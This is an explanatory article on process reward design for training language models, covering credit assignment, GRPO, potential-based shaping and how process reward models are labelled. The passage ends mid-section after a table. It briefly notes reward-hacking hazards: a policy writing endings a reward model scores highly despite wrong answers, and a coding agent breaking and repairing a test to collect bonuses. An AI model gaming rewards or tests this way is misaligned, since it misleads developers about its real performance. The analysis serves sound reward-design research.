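# Process reward design as credit assignment: how step rewards divide a final reward, and what finer units, hindsight and extra models cost

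## Training on a reward that arrives only at the end

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it to score higher next time. Developers use it to improve how large language models solve mathematics problems, write programs and operate software. In much of this work, the model receives a single score, called an outcome reward, after the last line of a solution or the last action of a task. The score is 1 if the answer is correct or the program passes its tests, and 0 if not. A process reward is given for an intermediate step, such as one line of a derivation. Designers of process rewards have to decide what each step deserves. This is a case of an older problem called credit assignment, which is working out how much each decision in a sequence contributed to the final result.

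### One round of training

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The model is the policy, written π, in the sense that it is a rule for choosing each token.

A round of training begins with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The policy writes a complete solution, called a rollout. A checker compares the final answer with the correct one and returns the reward R. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make each token in the rollout more or less probable given the text before it. After many rounds, the policy writes the favoured tokens more often after similar text.

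In this loop, the policy has no better solutions to learn from than the ones it produces. What it learns depends on which tokens in those solutions training makes more or less likely, and by how much.

### States, actions and values

For written reasoning, the state s is the prompt plus the prefix, the part of the solution written so far. The action a is the next token or the next whole step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, use whole steps as actions, so their state at step t is the prompt and all the steps before t. Adding the action to the prefix gives the next state, with no other change.

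Three quantities describe how well things are going:

- V(s), the value of a state, is the expected final reward when the policy continues from s. With a reward of 0 or 1 it is simply the chance of success.
- Q(s, a), the action value, is the expected final reward when the policy takes action a in state s and then continues as usual.
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage, is how much better that action is than the policy's average action at the same point.

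Suppose the policy is asked to add up all two-digit multiples of 7. There are thirteen of them, from 14 to 98, and they average 56, so the answer is 728. If the policy solves this half the time, V = 0.5 at the prompt. If it succeeds nine times in ten once it has correctly counted thirteen terms, the counting step has Q = 0.9 and an advantage of 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4. These values depend on the policy as well as the problem. A stronger model might recover from a wrong count almost every time, so the correct count would have a smaller advantage for that model.

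The definition must be wider for agents, which are models that act on something outside their own text, such as a code repository, and read what comes back. A turn is one model output plus the environment's response. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) defines the state, action and reward for agents that repair software. The true state includes the file system, the source code and the running processes, and most of it is hidden. The policy receives only the history, which consists of the task description, its earlier commands, and the resulting output and error messages. An action is a full command, often preceded by reasoning, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The reward is 1 if the final patch passes the test suite and 0 otherwise.

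The definitions of V and Q still apply, but each now averages over more. The environment may respond to the same command in several ways, so Q averages over those responses as well as the policy's later choices. Two attempts with identical histories can also be in different hidden states, for example if a package is installed in one and missing in the other. A value computed from the history averages over both cases.

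### What multiplies each token's update

Let J be the expected final reward, the thing training tries to increase. The policy gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters so that J rises:

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Aₜ ]

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this as one of the most common estimators, with an estimate in place of the true advantage. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in parameters that makes token aₜ more probable after prefix sₜ. Credit assignment enters the update through the advantage Aₜ, a number that multiplies this term. The update raises the token's probability if Aₜ is positive and lowers it if Aₜ is negative, and the size of Aₜ sets how strongly.

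A single rollout gives the final reward R but not the advantage of any of its tokens. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, therefore multiplies each token's ∇ log π by R, usually after subtracting a baseline b such as the average reward. Subtracting b does not change the average update as long as b does not depend on the action. This is because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, so the average of ∇ log π over those actions is zero, and multiplying it by b still gives zero. Using R is justified because its average over all rollouts that pass through the same state and take the same action is Q, by definition. R − b therefore gives the right update on average, although in any single rollout it can be badly wrong for any single token.

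### Minsky's question

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, named the credit assignment problem in 1961. His example was a game such as chess, which ends in a win or a loss after a vast number of internal decisions. He asked how a learning machine could divide the credit for a win among those decisions. Cheng and colleagues still use his wording as their definition.

Minsky considered dividing the credit equally, so that if a task involves a million decisions, each receives a millionth of the credit. He thought this worked only in special situations where the reinforced parts are independent enough of one another, and that machines that learned this way were therefore weak at solving problems. One of his examples was a learning program by Friedberg that tried to write 64-instruction computer programs. After each success, it reinforced the individual instructions,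 each in its own location. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky thought this was because credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together.

He also endorsed an argument by Allen Newell, who doubted that "win, lose or draw" contains enough information for a machine to learn anything in the time available. Newell wanted to get more information from each game by rewarding the player for reaching subgoals. Process rewards descend from that proposal.

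### GRPO: the same number for every token

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training language models on outcome rewards, comes close to the equal division that Minsky distrusted. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of rollouts. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and uses the result as the advantage of every token in that rollout.

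Here is one group of four rollouts on the problem about multiples of 7. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so a success gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and a failure gets −1.

| Rollout | What the policy wrote | R | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts 13 terms, then 13 × 56 = 728 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Counts 13 terms, then 13 × 56 = 718 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Counts 14 terms, then 14 × 56 = 784 | 0 | −1 |
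| 4 | Counts 14 terms, corrects this to 13, then 13 × 56 = 728 | 1 | +1 |

(Code that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator gives ±0.87.)

In rollout 2, the count of thirteen is correct, and its advantage is +0.4 under the values assumed earlier. The multiplication error lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0, so its advantage is −0.9. GRPO gives both steps −1. In rollout 4, it gives +1 to both the wrong count and its correction.

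Many of these errors cancel as training goes on. Rollout 1 contains the same correct count as rollout 2 and makes it more likely, and over enough rollouts a good step appears more often in successes than in failures. The group mean serves as the baseline b. Because it includes the rollout's own reward, it shrinks every difference by a factor of 1 − 1/G, which doesn't change the direction of the update. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts relative to the others. In a group with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the single success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so a rare success has more weight than a common one.

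The original GRPO objective also averages over the tokens of each rollout. Each token in a 500-token solution therefore gets 1/500 of that rollout's advantage, which is almost exactly Minsky's equal share. Golubev and colleagues used a later variant, DAPO, which averages over all tokens in the batch instead, so longer rollouts count for more in total, but the advantage is still uniform within each rollout.

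Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO derives, trains a second model, the critic, to predict the value at each token. It uses those predictions to compute a separate advantage for each token, so training can make one token more likely and another less likely in the same rollout. *DeepSeekMath* dropped the critic because it is typically about as large as the policy, and because a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO kept PPO's safeguard against overly large updates. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that the objective multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio so that moving it far from 1 brings no gain.

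### Why length makes it worse

How much uniform credit hurts training depends on how many decisions share it, and solutions to mathematics problems can run to tens of thousands of tokens. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025, since updated with newer models) reports average output per mathematics problem, including reasoning, of about 11,400 tokens for Claude Opus 4.7, 19,100 for GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, and 53,100 for Kimi K2.6. Averages in its main table range from about 1,100 to 111,000 tokens, though Du, Kang and colleagues widened this range by choosing problems on which models differ greatly in length. On research-level problems, *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports averages between 22,000 and 80,000 tokens, depending on the model.

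For software agents, the number of turns is more informative. Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, examined 600 published attempts by two models, each running in two agent frameworks, and found median lengths of 60, 71, 97 and 134 turns. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found shorter runs on the SWE-Bench repair tasks, with medians of about 40 turns for a 30-billion-parameter model and just over 70 for a 550-billion-parameter model. Longer tasks need more turns. On the 113 tasks of the DeepSWE benchmark, the totals that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SPROUT* come to about 53 tool calls per attempt for GPT 5.6 Luna, 115 for Kimi K3 and 148 for Qwen3.8-27B.

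Token totals for agents overstate how many tokens need credit. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that agentic coding tasks use about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning task about code. Most of the difference is input, because the agent's software sends the whole history back to the model at every turn. The policy did not choose those repeated tokens again, so they need no credit.

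The more turns a task has, the harder it is to detect the effect of any one turn on the final reward. Suppose a task takes T turns and each contributes equally and independently to the result. Each turn then accounts for 1/T of the variation in the reward, and the rest is noise when estimating that turn's effect. The number of rollouts needed to detect the effect grows roughly in proportion to T. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, similarly estimates that with 100 turns and a reward of 0 or 1, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about 100 times worse than in single-turn reasoning. In real tasks, turns contribute less equally. When two or three turns decide the outcome, their effect is larger and easier to detect, but the routine turns around them still receive the same credit.

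Long rollouts cause a second problem, because a single mistake anywhere can reduce the reward to 0. If every rollout in a group fails, the mean reward and every advantage are 0, so the group contributes nothing to the update, however many correct steps it contains. Golubev and colleagues used ten rollouts per task. With groups of that size and a 5 percent success rate, every rollout fails in about 60 percent of groups (0.95¹⁰).

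Uniform credit can still train agents. Golubev and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise a 72-billion-parameter model from 20.5 to 39.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, with histories of up to 131,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues got mixed results from standard GRPO, which raised Qwen3.8-27B from 62.7 to 74.5 percent on SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard but lowered it from 37.2 to 33.6 percent on DeepSWE and from 49.4 to 39.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Their own method, which resumes attempts from saved intermediate points, improved all three scores. It also starts some of the resumed attempts with a corrective action that the policy writes using the test results, so better credit alone cannot explain the gain.

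### Scoring the steps

Process rewards address this problem by adding information before the end, usually from a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step. *DeepSeekMath* included a version of GRPO that uses such scores. It normalises all the step scores in a group together, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. Early and late tokens in one solution can therefore receive different advantages, even though they share the same final reward.

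Scoring each step takes more labor or computation than scoring the outcome, which for a mathematics problem requires only the known answer. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers have obtained step scores either by paying people to mark individual steps, as in the PRM800K dataset, or by having a model complete the solution many times from each intermediate point to see how often it succeeds. Annotators mark whether a step is correct, whereas repeated completion estimates the chance of success from that point.

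## Why a step score is a share of the final reward

The value V gives a way to divide one final reward among many steps. Number the steps of a solution from 1 to T, and let s₁ be the prompt and sₜ₊₁ the text after step t. V(s₁) is the reward the policy can expect before it writes anything. Once the solution is complete, nothing is left to chance, so its value is simply R. The difference between these two numbers is the sum of the changes along the way:

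R − V(s₁) = Σₜ [ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) ]

Every value between the first and the last appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This is called a telescoping sum. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) derives the identity for reinforcement learning in general. The identity holds for every rollout, not just on average, regardless of which policy generated it.

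The step scores add up to R − V(s₁), the final reward minus the reward expected at the start. Suppose the policy solves a problem 95 percent of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The step scores then add up to 0.05 if the solution is correct and −0.95 if it is wrong.

Here is a wrong solution to the problem about multiples of 7, which the policy solves half the time.

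| Step | What the policy wrote | V before | V after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The multiples run from 14 to 98 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 2 | There are 13 of them | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| 3 | Their average is 54 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 13 × 54 = 702, the final answer | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The credits sum to −0.5, which is R − V(s₁) = 0 − 0.5. Step 3 gets most of the negative credit because it gets the average wrong, which should be 56. Step 4 loses 0.2 even though its multiplication is right, because the policy still had a one-in-five chance of correcting the average before it answered. Steps 1 and 2 together earn +0.4, the same as the single counting step in the earlier example. Merging steps adds their credits, so the total doesn't depend on how the solution is divided into steps.

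### Advantage and luck

In pure text generation, each of these changes in value equals the step's advantage. Adding a step to a prefix determines the next state, so the action value Q(sₜ, aₜ) equals V(sₜ₊₁), and subtracting V(sₜ) gives the advantage.

For agents, the change in value after a step can differ from the step's advantage, because the environment also affects what happens next. Suppose an agent with a 0.5 chance of success tries to install a package. The download works 80% of the time, which raises the value (the chance of success) to 0.7. Otherwise the value drops to 0.2. The command has Q = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, so its advantage is +0.1. When the download fails, the value changes by −0.3, which is the sum of +0.1 for the decision and −0.4 for bad luck.

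Pan and Schölkopf treat the second part, luck, as the advantage of an imaginary player, nature, who chooses the environment's responses. For agents, the final reward therefore equals the starting value plus the advantages plus the luck. Luck averages to zero over the possible responses, so the change in value still estimates the advantage correctly on average, but with more noise. Separating luck from advantage requires a model of how the environment responds. Pan and Schölkopf trained one for MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, which are far easier to model than a software repository.

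When an agent sees only its history, new information is another source of luck. If a command's output reveals that a necessary library was missing from the start, the value falls at that turn, although the command did not cause the problem.

### Adding rewards without changing the goal

Reinforcement learning researchers used the same cancellation long before language models, when they wanted to speed up learning with extra rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives a number to every state, and adds this reward to each move from a state s to the next state s′:

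F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the usual choice for language models, the extra rewards in a rollout add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If Φ is 0 at every end state, the total is −Φ(s₁). This total is the same for every solution to a given prompt, so it doesn't change their ranking, even if Φ is a poor guide to progress. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the equivalent argument for tasks without an end, where discounting makes the final term vanish.

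Using V as the potential gives exactly the credits in the table. The first three steps receive +0.1, +0.3 and −0.7 from the shaping term. The last step receives the real reward, R = 0, plus a shaping term of 0 − 0.2.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) attributes the condition on end states to a 2017 paper by Grześ. If a developer uses a PRM's score as Φ and leaves the finished solution's score in place, the extra rewards add up to that score minus a constant. The policy can then gain by writing endings that the PRM scores highly, even if the answer is wrong.

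According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any extra reward that is not a difference of potentials may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to such rewards. For instance, a bonus for each test that starts to pass would let a coding agent earn reward indefinitely by breaking and repairing the same test. With a difference of potentials, breaking the test loses as much reward as repairing it gains. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that individual steps in such a loop can still have positive rewards, and that only the total gives the policy no reason to repeat the loop. Ng and colleagues also showed how to build potentials from subgoals like those Newell had proposed.

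*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a bonus the agent can collect only once does not create an endless loop, but can still change which attempts score best. Bonuses at every step are more dangerous in tasks that end, because they favour longer attempts.

Recent work on language models uses the construction more loosely. *TACO* (2026), a method for agents that use tools, stops the model partway through and tests whether it answers correctly. The test result is the potential, and the step signal is the difference between two such results. The method then applies GRPO's normalisation across whole groups of attempts, so the paper uses the theorem to argue for the form of the reward but claims no guarantee for the full algorithm. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses a potential based on V only to describe what a good step signal would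 look like, because the true V is unavailable.

Retraining the PRM alongside the policy changes the potential during training, and *Length Value Model* (2026) notes that the standard guarantee then no longer applies directly. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 extension of this guarantee to potentials that change over time. Scoring each rollout in a batch with one frozen copy of the PRM is enough to keep the sum telescoping.

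### Paying the reward out early

Shaping adds rewards on top of R, whereas *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) removes R from the end and spreads it over the steps of the rollout. As long as the step rewards in each rollout add up to R, every policy has the same expected total as before, so the best policy is the same even if R is divided badly.

Some divisions make learning much faster than others. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a division optimal if the expected sum of future step rewards is always zero, so that the effect of an action appears in the reward for that action, without delay. They prove that this happens exactly when the expected reward for a step is its action value minus that of the step before. In text, this is again the change in value. Because the step rewards must add up to R, the first step also receives the starting value. The wrong solution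 above would receive step rewards of 0.6, 0.3, −0.7 and −0.2, for a total of 0.

RUDDER estimates each step's share of the final reward with a recurrent neural network that learns from completed attempts to predict that reward. A step's share is the prediction after it minus the prediction before it. On artificial tasks with long delays, Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that RUDDER learned far faster than standard methods, including reward shaping. It also improved PPO's scores on Atari games, most clearly in those with delayed rewards.

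They argue that shaping is slower because it leaves the original reward at the end. This criticism is fair for a potential guessed in advance. But if the potential is the exact V, the last shaping term cancels the expected part of R, so shaping also meets their condition.

### Another policy's advantages also work

Nothing in the identity requires V to belong to the policy in training. Let μ be any other policy, such as an older copy of the model, and let π write the rollouts. Each rollout's reward is then μ's starting value plus the sum of μ's advantages along the rollout, plus any luck. Averaging over π's rollouts removes the luck:

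J(π) − J(μ) = E_π[ Σₜ A^μ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here J is the expected final reward of a policy, A^μ is the advantage under μ, and E_π is the average over rollouts by π. This result is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, use it to justify a class of process rewards. If μ's advantages are the only rewards, π's expected total is J(π) − J(μ). Training can't change J(μ), so the policy that collects the most process reward also earns the most final reward. Their Theorem 6 extends this to a PRM that only approximates A^μ. The possible loss grows with the number of steps, the PRM's typical error and the square root of a coverage factor, which measures how much more often some policy could visit a step than that step appears in the PRM's training data. A PRM can therefore be accurate on its own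 data and still give a weak guarantee if training leads the policy to write steps that are rare in that data.

Action values don't have this property. The action values of the wrong solution above sum to 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.7, while a correct solution that gives the answer in a single step gets 1.0. Training on the sum would therefore favour the wrong solution, whereas the credits sum to −0.5 for the wrong solution and +0.5 for the correct one. Action values count the same value more than once. Step 2's 0.9 includes 0.5 that was there before the policy wrote anything and 0.1 that came from step 1.

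Length isn't the only problem, as Jia and colleagues show with a task in which every route takes two steps. The first choice leads to state b or state c, and the second determines the reward, which is 1 or 0 in b and 2/3 or 1/2 in c. The policy μ goes to b and would make the worse choice in either state. This table gives the totals for each route when the second choice is the better one:

| Route | True reward | Sum of μ's action values | Sum of μ's advantages |
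|---|---|---|---|
| Through b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner that maximises the summed action values goes through c and loses a third of the available reward. The advantages add up to exactly the true rewards, because μ earns no reward.

This is an argument against summing action values as rewards. In the policy gradient, Q is a valid multiplier for its own step, as long as the algorithm doesn't add later Q values to it. *DeepSeekMath*'s version of GRPO subtracts the mean of all step scores in the group from each score before adding up the later ones. If the four-step and one-step solutions formed a group, that mean would be 0.54, and their sums would become −0.46 and +0.46 before scaling. The correct solution gets the higher sum in this case, but a long solution whose steps mostly score above the mean still gains from each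 extra step.

### What a policy's own advantages add

Suppose that a PRM is perfect and returns the exact advantages of the policy in training. Adding them to the final reward leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged. From step t onward, in text, the advantages add up to R − V(sₜ). If α is their weight, the total multiplier for step t becomes

R + α(R − V(sₜ)) = (1 + α)R − αV(sₜ)

The last term depends only on the text before the step, so it acts as a baseline and averages out. The rest is the ordinary outcome update multiplied by 1 + α, which a higher learning rate would also achieve. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves the underlying identity for language models when rewards are not discounted. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) proves that potential-based shaping in general does not change the expected policy gradient, and adds that it can make individual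 updates noisier.

A perfect PRM can still help by reducing noise. Three possible multipliers for step 2, the correct count, have the same effect on average over many rollouts:

- the final reward, R = 0;
- the final reward minus the baseline, R − V(s₂) = −0.6;
- the change in value at that step alone, +0.3.

The first two include the consequences of step 3, where the policy went wrong. Those later changes average to zero over the policy's continuations from the same text. Leaving them out therefore removes noise without removing signal, and in this rollout it also reverses the sign.

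The saving depends on accurate values. If the PRM gives 0.9 after step 1 when the true value is 0.6, the credits of the first two steps become +0.4 and 0 instead of +0.1 and +0.3. The error moves credit from one step to its neighbour without changing the total. An algorithm that uses each change alone trains on this error, while one that sums the changes from each step onward cancels it, up to a harmless baseline.

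The other way a PRM can help is by adding information that the policy's own outcomes lack, such as a person's marks on the steps. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gets this information from a second policy, called a prover, and trains process advantage verifiers to predict the prover's advantages. It uses a second policy because the first policy's own advantages would reproduce outcome training. A prover that can finish the problem from almost any prefix doesn't help either, because its chance of success barely changes from step to step.

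This is consistent with Theorem 6. Any policy's advantages, including the prover's, have the same total as the final reward, up to a constant, so they would leave the expected update unchanged if the algorithm credited each step with all the advantages that follow it. Setlur and colleagues instead hold the distribution of prefixes fixed and credit each step with only its own advantage under the prover. The multiplier is then Q^π + αA^μ, which can change the direction of the update. This may help the policy find solutions it would otherwise miss, but the guarantee of an unchanged goal no longer applies.

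### The process reward model inside GRPO

GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, but it still divides credit among steps when rollouts begin with the same tokens. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that its update is identical to that of an algorithm that uses a particular process reward model (PRM).

The proof adds up the gradient terms of rollouts in a group that start with the same tokens. At each shared token, every rollout contributes the same ∇ log π multiplied by its own advantage, so the terms sum to ∇ log π times the number of rollouts times their average advantage. GRPO therefore acts as if each shared token had a reward equal to the mean final reward of these rollouts. That mean estimates V at the end of the shared prefix, with one sample per rollout. The same argument applies to any subset of these rollouts that shares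 a longer prefix.

In the earlier group of four, rollouts 1 and 2 both began by counting thirteen terms, and one succeeded. If they used the same words, the count got +1 from one rollout and −1 from the other, for a net credit of 0. If rollout 4 had also failed, the mean reward would have been 0.25, and the average credit would have been +0.58 for the count of thirteen and −0.58 for the count of fourteen. So some of the cancellation that ordinarily takes many rounds of training happens within a single group.

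The proof assumes that the loss averages over all the tokens in the group, as DAPO's does, and that the algorithm makes only one update per batch, so clipping never applies.

How much this matters depends on how much text the rollouts share. Sullivan and Koller trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. With six rollouts per group, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no such branching, and with 36 rollouts none of 1,100 did. These figures can overstate the overlap, because a group counts as branching if just two of its rollouts agree for one token longer than the whole group does. Overlap grew substantially as the models improved, but it always lies at the beginning of a solution. After a rollout separates from all the others, every remaining token gets the same credit.

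The hidden PRM also compares each prefix with the average for the prompt rather than with the prefix just before it, so a useless sentence after a good start gets the same credit as the start, as long as all the rollouts with that start include the sentence.

Sullivan and Koller see a different flaw. GRPO counts a prefix once for every rollout that contains it, so if most continuations of the prefix fail, GRPO lowers its probability several times, even if the best rollout in the group also starts that way. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's update by the number of rollouts that contain it. In a toy task built to produce this problem, GRPO sometimes found the best path early and then abandoned it. In one setting, averaged over the last 50 training steps of five runs, GRPO followed that path 0 percent of the time and λ-GRPO 75 percent. On real mathematics benchmarks, λ-GRPO did better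 in 15 of 20 comparisons between small models, though many of the differences were within the margin of error.

It is debatable whether λ-GRPO corrects a flaw. GRPO's update follows the gradient of the expected reward because it counts common prefixes more often, and common prefixes affect the expected reward more. λ-GRPO gives up some of that accuracy to keep the model sampling rare prefixes, so its gains are better evidence for the value of exploration than for more accurate credit.

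### Many divisions have the same total

Step scores that add up to the correct total are only weak evidence that each step got the right credit. The wrong solution's total of −0.5 could equally be split into four shares of −0.125 or assigned entirely to the last step. Researchers have used quite different rules to divide a final reward. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists several besides RUDDER's, including giving every step an equal share and using a least-squares fit to find step rewards whose sums match the observed totals.

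Observing only the total reward of each rollout determines the step rewards only up to potential-based shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that if two sets of step rewards give totals that differ by the same constant on every possible rollout, each is a potential-based shaping of the other, ignoring moves that can never occur.

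A second condition can determine how the total is divided. Pan and Schölkopf require that the credits of the possible actions in each state average to zero under the chosen policy, and that luck averages to zero over the environment's responses. If the data are varied enough, only the true advantages and luck meet these requirements and fit the totals. Giving every step of a failed solution an equal share of −0.125 breaks the first requirement wherever the policy's choice made no difference to the chance of success. Because the condition depends on the policy, the same step can deserve different credit as training proceeds.

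PRMs meet this condition only approximately. Zhang calls their scores proxies until someone calibrates them against what happens when the policy continues from that point or takes a different action. The same is true of scores from critics and judge models.

Correctness labels need not add up to the final reward. An annotator who gives 1 to a correct step and 0 to an incorrect one would give the first two steps of the wrong solution 1 each and the third 0. The fourth could get either, since its multiplication is right but starts from a wrong number. The total is 2 or 3 for a solution with R = 0, while a correct one-step solution gets 1. Added up as rewards, these labels reward writing more correct steps, and Ng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover them. Some designers use the minimum or the product of the scores instead of the sum.

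## What a step score should measure: correctness, chance of success or progress

Developers have trained PRMs towards three targets. The first is correctness, meaning that a step is true and follows from what came before. The second is the chance of success after the step, which is the value V. The third is progress, meaning how much the step changes that chance.

The targets often agree, but they differ on this wrong solution to the problem about multiples of 7. We assume that the policy sometimes detects a wrong count but never rechecks an average.

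| Step | What the policy wrote | Correct in itself? | Chance of success after it | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | We need the sum of the two-digit multiples of 7 | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | There are 14 of them | No | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 3 | Check: (98 − 14) / 7 + 1 = 13, so there are 13 | Yes | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| 4 | Their average is 98 / 2 = 49 | No | 0 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 13 × 49 = 637, the final answer | Yes | 0 | 0 |

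Step 1 gets full marks for correctness but makes no progress, because it leaves the policy's chance of success at 0.5. Step 2 is false, but one continuation in five still reaches the right answer. Step 3 corrects the error, and the progress scores for steps 2 and 3 add up to +0.4, the same as for counting correctly at the first attempt. The multiplication in step 5 is correct, but by then the solution could no longer succeed.

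A step score should measure correctness if someone will rely on the written reasoning, and mostly the chance of success if a search program will use it to choose which unfinished solution to extend. Progress is the natural target for dividing up a final reward, because progress is the change in value at each step, and these changes sum to R − V(s₁).

### Correctness: people marking steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues collected human marks on a model's solutions to grade-school word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step said something false, or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it. Every earlier step counted as correct, and every step from the mistake onward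 as incorrect. This rule labels the repair in step 3 incorrect because it comes after the wrong count.

A PRM trained on these 9,856 labels chose among 96 solutions to each test problem. Its chosen answer was wrong 14.1 percent of the time, compared with 14.8 percent for a reward model trained only on final answers. Among chosen solutions with the right answer, 3.5 percent of the PRM's contained a wrong step, compared with 4.4 percent of the outcome-trained model's, a difference well within the disagreement between annotators. Majority voting without a reward model did much worse, with 22.3 percent of answers wrong and a wrong step in 11.4 percent of the solutions with the right answer.

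The two reward models were so close partly because the outcome-trained one had learned something like step correctness. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a wrong step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

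*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder competition problems and far more labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Annotators marked a step "positive" if it was correct, reasonable, easy to verify and made progress towards the solution, "neutral" if it lacked only the progress, and "negative" otherwise. Step 1 in the table would be neutral, so the instructions did separate a useless restatement from a useful step.

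The scoring then dropped the distinction by counting neutral steps as either positive or negative. For each of 500 test problems, a model wrote 1,860 solutions, and the PRM picked the one with the highest product of step scores. The pick was correct for 78.2 percent of problems when neutral steps counted as positive, and for 77.4 percent when they counted as negative. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to pick from for each, the PRM was correct on 72.9 percent, an outcome-trained reward model on 63.8 percent and majority voting on 61.3 percent.

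The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison in which they used their large PRM to label the same solutions both by step and by outcome. Training on step labels still produced the better reward model at every amount of data. They explain that an outcome label doesn't show where a wrong solution went wrong, so the reward model has to infer it. They call this a credit-assignment problem, but it arises in training the reward model, and they deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions.

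That is a serious objection to describing every PRM as a credit assigner. Both groups built PRMs mainly to check and rank solutions. A PRM can do this by reliably scoring sound solutions above flawed ones, even if its step scores do not divide the final reward among the steps.

The objection holds for ranking but not for training. When an algorithm multiplies a step's update by a PRM's score, that score acts as the step's credit, whatever its designers meant it to measure. *DeepSeekMath* used PRM scores in this way. Uesato and colleagues did something similar in one experiment. The policy wrote 96 candidates for each next step, the PRM selected one, and the policy then trained on the assembled solutions. This gave 12.9 percent wrong answers, about the same as the 12.7 percent from training on complete solutions that the outcome-trained model selected.

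### Chance of success: the step and whoever finishes it

Labels from repeated completions depend on the model that finishes the solution as well as on the step. A strong model can recover from a wrong step, and a weak one can fail even when the step is correct. Suppose a step is labelled correct if any of eight completions succeeds. The wrong count in step 2 would then get that label 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁸), while the correct multiplication in step 5 would never get it.

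In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team measured the consequences by training 7-billion-parameter PRMs on four sets of labels. They tested how often each PRM picked a correct solution out of eight, and how well it located the first wrong step on the ProcessBench benchmark. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on fully correct ones.

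| Source of the labels | Training samples | Best of 8 (%) | Finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, public Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Completions, the team's own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model judging the same data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

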